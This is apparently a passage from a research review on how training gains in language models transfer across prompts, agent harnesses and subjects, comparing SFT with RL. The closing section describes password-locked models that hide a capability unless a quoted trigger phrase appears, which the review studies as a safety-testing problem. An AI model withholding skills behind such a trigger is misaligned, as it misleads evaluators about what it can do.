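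The other task, General Points, gave a similar result. The model had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24, and the training prompts always counted jacks, queens and kings as 10. When the test prompt counted them as 5, the Qwen model's score rose from 23% with fixed prompts to 71% with varied ones. When it counted them as 12, the model also had to calculate with numbers that training had not covered, and varied prompts were not enough. They gave only 9% alone, compared with 85% for worked reasoning alone and 90% for the two together.

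The frozen prompt explanation fits both models' results on Sokoban and the Llama model's on General Points, where Llama scored 71% under the training rules and 68% in the fake environment. It doesn't fit the Qwen model's result on General Points, because Qwen scored only 1% in the fake environment and so wasn't simply applying the old card values. Qwen had also learned the task less well, solving 61% under the training rules.

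The comparison with RL also needs care, because the SFT models were imitating a model trained by RL. Their worked reasoning came from Qwen3-8B after RL on the same tasks, with the wrong solutions removed. The RL runs also appear to have used fixed prompts. Among the models trained on fixed prompts, RL did better than worked reasoning with mixed symbols (55% against 22%) and worse with numbers (69% against 80%). These results show that better examples can remove much of the weakness blamed on SFT, but they don't show that SFT and RL generalize equally well from the same prompts. Lin and colleagues also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the tests, so all the figures are somewhat inflated.

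Instruction tuning probably gives some of the same protection, since FLAN used ten templates per dataset and T0 also varied its prompts, so neither was trained on a single wording per dataset. Lin and colleagues also tried keeping the tuned model close to its starting weights or outputs. This made it more robust to new instructions, but varying the prompts helped more.

### Coding agents in a second harness

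For an agent, the format includes everything the harness controls, from tool names to the form of tool results. Two harnesses can differ in all of this while presenting the same bug in the same code.

Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Orchard*, tested how far a coding skill carries over between two such harnesses. OpenHands has a full set of tools and returns structured results. The much simpler mini-swe-agent lets the model run shell commands, edit files and submit its work. A stronger model, MiniMax-M2.5, attempted the same software problems in both harnesses. The team then used SFT to train one copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on about 12,000 successful runs from OpenHands and another on about 12,000 from mini-swe-agent. They tested both copies on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that each require a fix that passes the project's tests. The table gives the percentage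 of issues solved.

| Trained in | Tested in mini-swe-agent | Tested in OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 57.9 | 19.0 |
| OpenHands | 28.0 | 53.5 |
| Neither (starting model) | not reported | 22.0 |

Training in OpenHands raised the OpenHands score by 31.5 points, while training in mini-swe-agent left it 3 points below the starting model's. That 3-point difference is only 15 issues and could be chance, but there is no sign of any gain. We can't tell from the 28.0% how much carried over in the other direction, because the table has no starting score for mini-swe-agent. Peng and colleagues suggest that runs in the richer harness transfer somewhat better to the simpler one, but mini-swe-agent may simply be easier to use.

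Two other published coding models, Scale-SWE and OpenSWE-32B, had similar problems when Peng and colleagues tested them in new harnesses. Scale-SWE's developers report that it solves 64.0% of issues in OpenHands. In two other harnesses, mini-swe-agent and Kimi-CLI, it produced malformed tool calls and had no valid score. OpenSWE-32B's developers report 62.4%. It solved 54.9% in mini-swe-agent but only 3.6% in Kimi-CLI. OpenSWE-32B's training harness is uncertain, because *Orchard* lists the 62.4% under OpenHands in one table and under SWE-agent in another.

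The team's own full model did better. They trained it on 107,185 runs, most of them from mini-swe-agent and about 11% from OpenHands. After SFT it solved 64.3% of the issues in mini-swe-agent, 62.1% in OpenHands and 45.0% in Kimi-CLI, which was not used for any training runs. Peng and colleagues credit the variety of harnesses, teacher models and software projects in the data. The comparison can't separate these causes, and the three systems compared also started from different models. Even with this variety, the model scored 19 points lower in the new harness than in mini-swe-agent.

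### Office assistants trained in one harness or several

*OpenForge RL* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found partial transfer between harnesses. The study used three harnesses for everyday work such as reading email, searching a knowledge base and updating a helpdesk ticket. OpenClaw and OpenAI's Codex are large systems with many built-in tools, and ZeroClaw is a lightweight version of OpenClaw. The researchers took the same starting model as Peng and colleagues, trained it by SFT on another model's successful runs and then continued with RL. They compared training in ZeroClaw alone with training in all three harnesses, using the same tasks and recipe. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved at the first attempt on ClawEval, a benchmark for assistants that do this kind of work, with gains over the starting model in brackets.

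| Trained in | Tested in ZeroClaw | Tested in Codex | Tested in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither SFT nor RL (starting model) | 32.5 | 12.2 | 11.4 |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0 (+13.5) | 16.8 (+4.6) | 14.7 (+3.3) |
| All three | 48.5 (+16.0) | 32.5 (+20.3) | 20.9 (+9.5) |

How well the skill carried over depends heavily on the measure. In points, the transfer ratio from ZeroClaw is 0.24 for OpenClaw and 0.34 for Codex. With relative gains, the ratios are 0.70 and 0.91, but the Codex ratio is close to 1 only because the starting scores there were so low. The study has no model trained in OpenClaw or Codex alone, so the joint training is the nearest substitute for direct training. ZeroClaw training produced 35% of the joint gain in OpenClaw and 23% of the joint gain in Codex. Transfer to Codex is thus higher than transfer to OpenClaw on the first two measures but lower on the third.

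The last row shows that training in several harnesses need not weaken performance in any one of them. The ZeroClaw score was 2.5 points higher than after training in ZeroClaw alone. The row does not show transfer to unseen harnesses, since the model had practised in all three. Its training may also have included a basic loop of reasoning and tool calls, because its scores are the same as those of the study's main model, which trained in that loop as well as the three harnesses.

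Harnesses also differ in difficulty before any training. The starting model solved nearly three times as many tasks in ZeroClaw as in OpenClaw, so a low score in OpenClaw doesn't by itself show that transfer failed. Developers can add new tools to ZeroClaw directly. OpenClaw and Codex don't easily allow this, so the researchers described the benchmark's tools to the model in text files. OpenClaw also gave the model much longer prompts, and the model's score there remained low even after joint training.

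Some of what a model learns may be useful only in certain harnesses. Yu and colleagues found that RL made their main model use the specialized tools in ZeroClaw more often, while the share of tool calls that went to the general-purpose shell fell from 22.6% to 13.9%. That habit is likely to help less in a harness where those tools are harder to reach. Other habits, such as rereading a file after changing it, should be useful in any harness. RL also strengthened that habit in tests with Codex.

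### Varying the harness systematically

If variety helps, developers need to know how much of it and of what kind. Some had already begun to vary their training harnesses, and the technical report on KAT-Coder-V2.5 (2026) is one developer's own account. Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, made the variation systematic. They divided a harness into five components and wrote three versions of each:

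- The system prompt gives the model its role and rules. One version states them plainly, and the others embed them in a product description or a story.
- The tool interface uses the original tool names, related names or names that reveal nothing about what a tool does. The last two versions also include useless tools as distractions.
- The observation is the text that comes back from a tool, with or without additional material around it.
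- Context management determines how much of the history the model still receives and whether the harness compresses it.
- The workflow is the procedure the model must follow.

All combinations together make $3^5 = 243$ harnesses. The team trained on 18 of them, chosen so that every pair of versions from two different components appeared equally often. Two components with three versions each have nine possible pairs, so the number of harnesses must be a multiple of nine:

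$$N = 9\lambda, \qquad N \ge 1 + 5(3-1) = 11$$

$\lambda$ is the number of times each pair appears, and the second condition is a general lower bound for designs of this kind. Nine harnesses would be too few, so the minimum is 18, with each pair appearing twice. The model trained on each task in two harnesses that differed in as few components as possible.

The team compared this with RL in a single harness that used the basic version of every component. They tested both models on 18 combinations that neither had trained on, and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which was not part of their design. The table gives average scores over three benchmarks of office and professional work after training with GRPO.

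| Model and training | 18 held-out combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 19.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, one harness | 31.1 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, 18 harnesses | 40.9 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 30.8 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, one harness | 39.1 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, 18 harnesses | 44.4 | 41.2 |

Claude Code is the harder test of transfer. The model trained in 18 harnesses had already been trained on every component version in the held-out combinations, though not together. The model trained in one harness had been trained on only the basic versions, so the first column favours the varied training. In Claude Code, where neither had this advantage, training in one harness added about 4 points and training in 18 added 13 for the smaller model and 9 for the larger one. Some scores fell even though the averages rose. After training in one harness, the smaller model scored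 5.8% in Claude Code on the benchmark of professional tasks, slightly less than before training.

With PPO, another common RL algorithm, the larger model gained about as much from the extra harnesses as with GRPO. The smaller model's average gain across all the tests shrank from about 9 points to 3, and in Claude Code on one benchmark it almost disappeared (47.8% against 47.7%).

Training in more harnesses barely lowered performance in the original one. On one benchmark, the larger model scored 59.8% in the original harness after training only there, and 59.6% after training in 18 harnesses. The version trained in one harness scored only 48.1% on the held-out combinations and 46.0% in Claude Code, while the version trained in 18 scored 58.6% and 49.6%. A developer who tested only in the original harness would have missed these differences.

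Training on all 243 harnesses worked less well than training on the chosen 18 with the same budget, even though the 243 included the ones used in the test. A random set of 18 also did worse than the chosen set. Three harnesses, enough to include every version of each component once, already produced much of the benefit. On one benchmark, the smaller model scored 37.3% on the held-out combinations after training in one harness, 48.8% after three and 52.8% after 18. Most of the improvement on that benchmark seems to have come from varying every component, which was also the purpose of Lin and colleagues' random words.

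Training in one complicated harness did not fully substitute for training in many simpler ones. After RL in OpenClaw, the smaller model averaged 33.4% in Claude Code and the larger 36.3%, compared with 37.2% and 41.2% after training in the 18 simpler harnesses. SFT on runs from a complex harness did slightly better than RL in OpenClaw, at 35.1% and 38.1%. This suggests that SFT alone may not explain the lack of transfer in Peng and colleagues' experiment, although the tasks and training data were quite different.

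### Does the model lack the skill or only the means to use it?

Peng and colleagues' matrix doesn't establish their conclusion that a model trained in one harness has not learned software skills that are independent of the harness. The model may have those skills but be unable to use them in another harness. For example, Lin and colleagues' Sokoban model would have seemed unable to plan if they had tested it only with the new names. The coding model that scored 19.0% in OpenHands may have learned nothing useful for that harness, or it may have become better at fixing bugs and worse at using OpenHands, with the two effects cancelling out.

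*Orchard* offers some evidence for the second explanation. A model trained only on about 12,000 OpenHands runs scored 53.5% in OpenHands. The full model, trained on roughly the same number of OpenHands runs plus about 95,000 from mini-swe-agent, scored 62.1%. Training on mini-swe-agent runs alone had not helped in OpenHands, but those runs may have helped once the model had also learned to work there. The full dataset also included other problems, a second teacher model and parts of unsuccessful runs, so they could also explain some of the gain. A fair test would add only mini-swe-agent runs on the same kind of problem.

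Counting invalid tool calls separately from failed attempts helps researchers interpret a low score. Scale-SWE's malformed calls in a new harness kept it from attempting any fixes, so they are not evidence about its ability to fix bugs. OpenSWE-32B's outputs in Kimi-CLI had a valid structure, but it solved only 3.6% of the issues, so syntax alone doesn't explain its failures. It may have misread tool results, lost track of its progress or stopped too early. Any of these could keep a model from using a skill it has, just as a wrong tool name could.

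The fake environment suggests a stronger test for agents. Researchers could place an adapter between the model and the new harness to translate calls from the old syntax to the new one. If the score recovers, the model had the skill but couldn't express it in the new syntax. An adapter that also restored the old prompts, results and stopping rules would rebuild the training harness. Changing one component at a time would avoid this and show which one caused the failure. Bai and colleagues' five components are well suited to such a test, but their main results average over combinations that change several at once.

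Another check is to train the model briefly in the new harness on tasks too easy to teach the skill itself. For example, a model might learn to open files and submit answers in OpenHands without fixing any real bugs. If its score on difficult bugs then rose to nearly the level of a model trained fully in OpenHands, the skill must have carried over from its earlier training. The untrained model should get the same practice, to show how much of the rise comes from learning the interface alone.

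If an unfamiliar harness prevents a model from using a skill it has, a low score in that harness is poor evidence that the model lacks the skill. Someone could make the skill usable again by writing a suitable adapter or briefly training the model in the new format.

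## Training on one subject and testing on others

Changing the subject changes the task, unlike renaming a tool or rewording an instruction. A model trained on competition mathematics may have to write programs, plan or hold a conversation, and much of what it practised may be irrelevant. Developers still count on some of it carrying over, because mathematics has exact answer keys and most of the work people give to models does not.

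### Mathematics training in released models

Huan and colleagues looked for this kind of transfer in more than 20 open-weight models that developers had tuned for reasoning. They used twelve benchmarks: four in mathematics, four in other reasoning (programming, graduate-level science, planning and medical exam questions), and four that needed little reasoning and tested skills such as following instructions or answering questions in a conversation. For most of the models that did well in mathematics, the gains didn't carry over to other subjects. RL models transferred better than SFT models across sizes and model families, and SFT models often did worse than their base models on the tasks that needed little reasoning.

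The survey can't show that the training method caused this difference, because SFT and RL models also tend to differ in their base model, training questions, source of answers and length of training. For example, SFT teams often use a stronger model to write the example answers, while RL teams need a base model that already succeeds sometimes. Some RL models also went through SFT first, so the two groups overlap.

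Huan and colleagues therefore trained three copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics questions. Two copies imitated correct answers from the larger Qwen3-32B, one using answers written in think mode and the other using answers written in no-think mode. The third learned from its own answers through GRPO. The table gives the average change in points for each group of benchmarks, calculated from the published scores. The average for other reasoning benchmarks is given both with and without ACPBench, a planning test.

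| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other reasoning without ACPBench | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, think-mode answers | +22.1 | +15.2 | +0.9 | −24.5 |
| SFT, no-think answers | +4.6 | +14.0 | −0.9 | −16.6 |
| RL | +26.2 | +20.8 | +9.5 | +7.6 |

The RL model did best in every column. Nearly all of the SFT models' gain in other reasoning came from ACPBench, which doesn't distinguish the two methods because all three models rose on it from 10.7% to between 65% and 70%. The transferability index obscures this. Huan and colleagues report 68.6% for the think-mode SFT model and 79.6% for the RL model, but applying their formula to their scores gives about 86% and 84%, which would put SFT slightly ahead. Without ACPBench, the same formula gives roughly 0% for SFT and 15% for RL.

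Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, repeated the comparison with finer tests. They collected separate questions for calculation, listing cases, simulating a process, recalling facts and spotting errors, mostly by searching public datasets and filtering the results by hand. The RL models had fairly even profiles across the five skills. The SFT models improved sharply in one or two, often calculation or spotting errors, and fell below the base model in others, such as simulation. Both methods transferred only weakly to non-reasoning tasks. The two studies share an author and a training set-up, so the second is not independent confirmation of the first.

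The controlled run held the base model and the questions constant, but not who wrote the answers, and probably not how many answers each model was trained on. Later studies found that both the source and the number of answers matter.

### Games, code, puzzles and tables

For *Reasoning Gym*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built more than 100 programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. They used GRPO to train copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category of puzzle each, then tested them on other categories. The table gives the gains in points. "Cognition" covers pattern puzzles, and ARC is a set of visual analogies written as text.

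| Trained on | Algebra | Algorithms | Arithmetic | Cognition | Games | Geometry | Graphs | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting score) | 23.8 | 13.5 | 29.6 | 11.6 | 8.4 | 0.8 | 19.8 | 6.5 |
| Algebra | – | +7.2 | +16.6 | – | +0.8 | – | – | −2.3 |
| Algorithms | +29.1 | – | +15.6 | – | – | +22.3 | – | – |
| Logic | – | +2.9 | – | +13.3 | −0.8 | – | +9.1 | – |
| Games | +21.8 | – | – | +13.1 | – | +6.0 | +2.7 | −2.2 |

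Most of the gains are large, but the matrix is missing many entries. It leaves out each model's gain on its own training category, so readers can't calculate a transfer ratio.

The games row is the oddest. Training on games raised algebra scores by 21.8 points, but in a separate experiment, a model trained on some games improved only from 0% to 3.3% on a game it hadn't practised. Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that games teach a model to satisfy constraints, which also helps in algebra. But that skill should help at least as much in another game. The model may instead have learned something that any of the categories could teach, such as working through a problem to the end and stating the answer in the requested form. The training reward included a bonus for correct formatting, and rewards rose sharply early in training, partly because the models learned to earn that bonus. The scores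 in the table count only correct answers, but better formatting can raise those scores too.

Transfer also depended on the model. After training on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gained 9.7 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 1.1. Both gained 0.5 points on GSM8K's grade-school problems, which is less than the standard error.

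Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, found losses as well as gains when they trained Qwen2.5-7B by RL on mathematics, code or puzzles. They started from both the base model and its instruction-tuned version. Their two mathematics datasets were ordinary problems and Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. HumanEval and MBPP test the ability to write short Python programs. In knights-and-knaves puzzles, the solver works out who is lying, and in Zebra puzzles, the solver uses a list of clues to work out who owns what. The table gives changes in points.

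| Model and training | MATH500 | HumanEval | MBPP | Knights and knaves | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, mathematics problems | +19.6 | +11.9 | −25.6 | +8.9 | +21.2 |
| Base, Countdown | +10.8 | −46.3 | −29.4 | +3.5 | +20.8 |
| Base, code | −5.6 | +10.4 | +2.6 | −4.0 | +31.0 |
| Instruct, mathematics problems | +3.6 | −4.9 | −9.2 | +14.9 | −1.8 |
| Instruct, Countdown | +3.4 | −3.1 | −1.6 | +14.2 | −2.1 |
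| Instruct, code | +3.0 | +1.2 | +5.6 | +7.4 | +0.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that training on mathematics helps with puzzles and often hurts coding. The average scores support this, but the results on individual benchmarks are more mixed. The base model solved only 0.27% of the Zebra puzzles before training, and code training raised that score more than mathematics training did, so the rise had little to do with mathematics. The instruction-tuned model started at 31.5%, and its score barely changed. The knights-and-knaves puzzles are better evidence that mathematics helps, because mathematics training improved both models' scores on them.

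The damage to coding is just as uneven. Training the base model on mathematics problems raised its HumanEval score but sharply lowered its MBPP score, although the two tests ask for similar programs. Li and colleagues put three solved examples in each MBPP prompt and none in the HumanEval prompts, so the model may have become worse at using examples rather than at programming. Training on Countdown alone cut the HumanEval score from 70.1% to 23.8%. With ordinary mathematics problems added to the Countdown data, the score was 66.5%, so the more varied training data seems to have protected the coding skill.

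Li and colleagues traced some of the losses after code training to answer format. The base model had learned the rigid format of code solutions, so the scoring program often couldn't read its answers to other questions. The instruction-tuned model kept its flexibility and improved on most of the other tests. Training on logic-grid puzzles with a fixed answer layout had a similar side effect. The instruction-tuned model's Countdown score rose from 24.4% at first, then fell to 2.5%.

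Mathematics may not be a particularly good subject to train on. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran RL separately on six subjects, using 1,000 questions from each: mathematics, programming, logic, science, simulation and tables. Mathematics was among the subjects that transferred least. Training on it raised the simulation score by 5.0 points, while training on tables raised it by 14.6. On every subject tested, training on an even mix of all six beat training on any single subject.

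They also offer a way to predict transfer during training. Write $\theta$ for the model's weights, $\eta$ for the size of a training step, and $g_i$ and $g_j$ for the gradients of the training loss on subjects $i$ and $j$. After one small step on subject $i$, the loss on subject $j$ is approximately

$$L_j(\theta - \eta g_i) \approx L_j(\theta) - \eta \, (g_i \cdot g_j)$$

The step on $i$ also reduces the loss on $j$ if the two gradients point in similar directions, which makes their product positive, and increases it if they point in opposite directions. Yang and colleagues used this similarity, together with how much the model was currently learning from each subject, to decide which subject to train on next. Average accuracy was up to 2.8 points higher than with a schedule based only on current learning. The formula holds for a single small step, so it can't by itself explain why long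 training on games improves performance in algebra.

### Chat prompts and mathematics prompts

In all of these experiments, a program checked the answers. Conversation has no answer key, so developers usually train chat models with a reward model, a second model that has learned from human preferences to score replies. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, asked how far gains carry over between tasks with checkable answers and conversation. Earlier comparisons had changed the prompts and the reward together, but the team varied them separately. In each run, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts with the PPO algorithm. "Web" prompts are questions from many subjects, mostly scientific, with reference answers. In AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a judge model compares the trained model's replies with those of another model.

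| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | MBPP | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 44.1 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 61.1 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 57.6 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web, answer check | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 62.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 56.1 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
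| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Chat training improved MATH500 scores 93% as much as mathematics training did, and scores on the harder AIME problems 61% as much. It nearly matched mathematics training on HumanEval, but not on MBPP. Mathematics training also improved conversation, but only 45% as much as chat training did on AlpacaEval and 71% as much on Arena-Hard.

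Conversation improved most when training combined open-ended prompts with the reward model. Replacing the answer check with the reward model added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval with mathematics prompts, but 12.7 with Web prompts. Good replies to a competition problem differ little in quality, so training with the reward model helps less there. A mix of half mathematics and half chat prompts, all scored by the reward model, worked well, with MATH500 staying at 78.6% and AlpacaEval reaching 54.0%.

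These results don't show that training on chat prompts teaches mathematics. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model, although it is never given a reference answer, may have learned to favour correct reasoning, in which case the trained model picked up some of that preference. The chat prompts also cover many domains and may include technical questions. Finally, all the runs in the table finished within about two points of each other on MATH500, as one would expect if most of the gain came from making the base model's existing skills easier to use. Almost any sensible RL might do that.

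However, the gain came from better reasoning rather than better answer formatting. The team sorted the MATH500 errors into those with faulty reasoning and those with correct reasoning but a badly formatted answer. The untrained model made format errors on only 1.8% of the problems. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 19.6% after mathematics training and to 20.0% after chat training.

### Does RL carry over better than SFT?

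Lin and colleagues disputed the claim that SFT memorizes and RL generalizes, but Huan and colleagues' results fit it. The strongest recent support for the claim comes from a control experiment in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In its artificial task, the model reads a list of facts and rules about people with invented properties and must pick the one statement out of four that follows from them. The team trained Qwen3-4B on this task in several ways, always with the same prompts, and then tested the models on eight mathematics and science benchmarks.

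| Training | Trained task | Eight other benchmarks | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.35 | 49.39 | – |
| SFT, one pass through the data | 89.84 | 25.04 | −24.35 |
| SFT, two passes | 97.30 | 24.08 | −25.31 |
| RL, reward for format only | 37.43 | 49.36 | −0.03 |
| RL, random reward | 32.17 | 48.06 | −1.33 |
| RL, reward for correct answers | 90.30 | 55.72 | +6.33 |

SFT beat RL on the trained task but lost half of the model's performance elsewhere. The number of training sequences doesn't explain this, because the team used about 200,000 for each method. A difference in mastery doesn't explain it either, because after one pass the SFT model was as good at the task as the RL model and had already lost its other skills. The tests with format-only and random rewards showed that neither learning the answer format nor changing the weights by RL was enough to produce the gain.

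The two models still learned from different kinds of answers. The SFT model imitated finished proofs that a search program had found, and these contained no false starts. In an audit of correct answers, its answers averaged 6.6 statements, while the RL model's averaged 50.5. During RL, the average answer grew from 1,700 tokens to 5,600. RL therefore trained the model to search for a proof rather than just write one down, and searching is more likely to be useful on an unfamiliar problem. The experiment shows that RL beat SFT when the SFT data were short, perfect proofs, but it didn't test SFT on long, exploratory answers.

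Wang and colleagues also found that the gains depend on the content of the RL task. With the simplest "if–then" rules, the average on the eight benchmarks levelled off about 2.6 points above the start. With rules that also used "and", "or", "not" and "for all", it kept rising, to a gain of 10.66 points. Some of that gain came from longer training, but after about 100 steps in each setting, the average had already risen 6.33 points with the richest logic, compared with 2.32 with the simplest.

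Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, tested the kind of SFT that this control did not include. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base, the model that Huan and colleagues had used, on 20,480 correct mathematics answers with long reasoning, again from Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, they saw the familiar weak transfer. Over longer training, scores in other subjects typically dipped, recovered and then rose above the starting level. The table gives final scores. LiveCodeBench tests programming, GPQA-Diamond tests graduate-level science, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

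| SFT data | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| 20,000 long answers, one pass | 92.9 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 59.8 |
| 2,500 long answers, eight passes | 94.9 | 51.7 | 59.9 | 63.4 |
| 20,000 long answers, eight passes | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same answers without the reasoning | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Countdown with long reasoning | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |
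| NuminaMath, lower-quality solutions | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |

The second and third rows show that, with the same number of training steps and the same batch size, training repeatedly on a small set of answers worked better than training once on a large set. Training on long answers to Countdown, a simple number game, raised the science score by 8.9 points, more than training on mathematics answers without the reasoning did. Ren and colleagues think that habits such as checking a result and going back when an approach fails carry over, and that the mathematical content matters less. Training on poor solutions lowered every score in the table.

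Scores dropped broadly, even in mathematics, after sixteen passes over the data at a high, constant learning rate. Weaker models gained little or nothing from the same data and tended to copy the length of the answers rather than the method. Safety got worse as reasoning improved.

Ren and colleagues controlled the length of training and the quality of the data, but the comparisons described here include no RL run of their own. They show that SFT can transfer, but not that it transfers as well as RL. Huan and colleagues used the same base model, so a rough comparison is possible. In their experiment, RL raised GPQA-Diamond scores by 15.1 points and LiveCodeBench scores by 10.9. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, eight passes of SFT raised them by 19.2 and 17.6. But the untrained model scored differently in the two teams' tests, so the gap between those gains may not mean much.

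Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, made the direct comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B by RL on mathematics, which raised its average on twelve other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. For each question, RL had sampled eight answers, while SFT normally gets one. The team therefore built SFT datasets of different sizes:

- With one correct answer per question, about 15,000 in all, SFT did about as well as RL in mathematics and clearly worse on other tasks.
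- With as many correct answers to each question as RL had produced, about 39,000, SFT came close to RL on the other tasks.
- With about 98,000 wrong answers added, to match everything RL had sampled, SFT did as well as RL. Hou and colleagues suggest that wrong answers still contain useful correct steps.

To find out why more answers help, the team had another model label the methods used in each solution. It found 138 methods, many of them rare. Larger datasets included more of the rare methods, and models trained on these datasets used those methods more often on other tasks and solved more questions with them.

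The results also depended on whether the answers came from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, or from the copy of Qwen2.5-7B that the team had trained by RL. With one answer per question, answers from the RL-trained copy worked better, and a mixture of 70% from that copy and 30% from Qwen3-14B worked better still. With the full number of answers, training on a 90–10 mixture worked better than RL.

This is good evidence that imitation does not in itself prevent transfer. It's weaker evidence that a developer could do without RL, since an RL-trained model wrote 90% of the best dataset. RL may be valuable mainly as a way to produce many varied answers in a style close to the model's own. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' SFT data had one uniform style and was not written by a language model, so their results are compatible with those of Hou and colleagues, even though the conclusions sound opposed.

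Some of the SFT models' scores also fell too far for lost knowledge to explain. GPQA-Diamond has four options per question, so a model could score about 25% by guessing. Wang and colleagues' SFT model scored 9.2%, and a model that Yin and colleagues fine-tuned on 5,000 mathematics solutions scored 10.1%. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options, and one of Hou and colleagues' SFT models scored 1.1% on it, against 45.7% for the RL model. That test accounts for 3.7 points of the difference between the two models' averages over the twelve tasks. Scores so far below chance suggest that the models often gave no usable answer, perhaps because they ran out of space or used the wrong format.

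Results on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can tell if an answer contains invented facts, suggest the same thing. The score of Huan and colleagues' think-mode SFT model fell from 35.7% to 2.3%, while the same base model rose from 54.7% to 75.2% after Ren and colleagues gave it a single pass of similar training. This gap is hard to explain unless the two teams prompted the model or read its answers differently. A model that can't deliver its answer still fails the user, but a few examples in the right format might fix that, whereas lost knowledge would require retraining.

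### An answer template mistaken for transfer

Format can also create a gain. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, trained Qwen3-4B to disprove false mathematical claims. They removed one condition from each of a set of true theorems, which made many of them false. The model had to write a short Python expression for an object that met the remaining conditions but broke the conclusion, and a program checked it. Training consisted of SFT on 1,000 examples, followed by RL. The model disproved 30% of the claims before training and nearly 50% after RL.

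They then tested the models on ordinary mathematics, with the same prompts before and after training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four training runs. The RL column shows results for the version rewarded only for complete success.

| Test | Untrained | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 13 | 55 | 65 |
| GSM8K | 83 | 82 | 88 |
| College mathematics (100 questions) | 34 | 54 | 72 |
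| AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 0 | 7 | 8 |

The 52-point gain in the first row, on competition problems after practice at disproving algebra claims, overstates how much skill transferred. It would otherwise be one of the largest cases of transfer on record. Zouak and colleagues explain that the untrained model scored 13% largely because it ignored the answer template, and that SFT taught it to follow one. As a check, they used GSM8K, where the untrained model already formatted its answers correctly, and found that SFT added nothing and RL added about 5 points. Those 5 points are a better estimate of the transferred skill, although GSM8K is easier and left less room to improve.

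Another laboratory's measurement supports this reading. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B in no-think mode on the same 500 problems before training it, and it solved 83.9% of them. The two teams used different prompts and may have allowed different answer lengths, but the model evidently had the skill before training. Even after RL, Zouak and colleagues' model scored 19 points below Wang and colleagues' result for the untrained model. Zouak and colleagues nevertheless cite the full 52-point gain as some of the strongest evidence that practice with counterexamples improves mathematical reasoning in general. Counting format errors separately from reasoning errors, as Yin and colleagues did, would have shown how much of the gain came from fixing format errors.

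The same problem affects the study's main finding, which concerns true theorems. All the training claims were false, and after SFT the model treated true theorems as false too. Under the training prompt, it recognized 27% of them as true before SFT and none afterwards in any of the four runs. The model had learned to produce counterexamples and carried this over to theorems that have none. RL repaired this, but how well depended on the reward. With a reward only for complete success, the model recognized 66% of the true theorems. With partial credit for meeting some of the conditions, it recognized 33%, because even a failed counterexample then earned more than reporting that it had found none.

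The collapse after SFT is real, since the model called 70% of the true theorems false when asked directly. It is less certain that RL then made the model better than it was at the start. On the same test, the untrained model called 36% of the theorems true and only 2.6% false, and ran out of tokens before giving a verdict on the other 62%. The RL model called 75% true, but it could have done so just by finishing its answers. The test also contained only true theorems, so a model that called everything true would have scored 100%.

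## Skills trained to appear only with a cue

When a trained skill fails to appear in a new language or harness, researchers usually have to work out afterwards whether the model lacks the skill or just can't use it there. They can avoid this problem by training a model to do a task well only when the prompt contains a certain cue, so they know that the model has the skill and what controls it. They can then fine-tune the model without the cue on one subject or in one language, and see how much of the hidden skill returns in other subjects or languages.

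### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) used this design in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* because they worried that a developer who can't get a model to show a dangerous skill during safety testing might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't have it.

For most tasks, the team first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to do the task as well as it could. They then trained a locked copy on two kinds of examples. If the password "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" appeared before and after the problem, the answer came from the strong model. If the password was missing, the answer came from a much weaker model, usually Pythia-1B. Most examples without the password had some other sentence in its place, such as a remark about swordfish, so the locked model had to learn the exact password.

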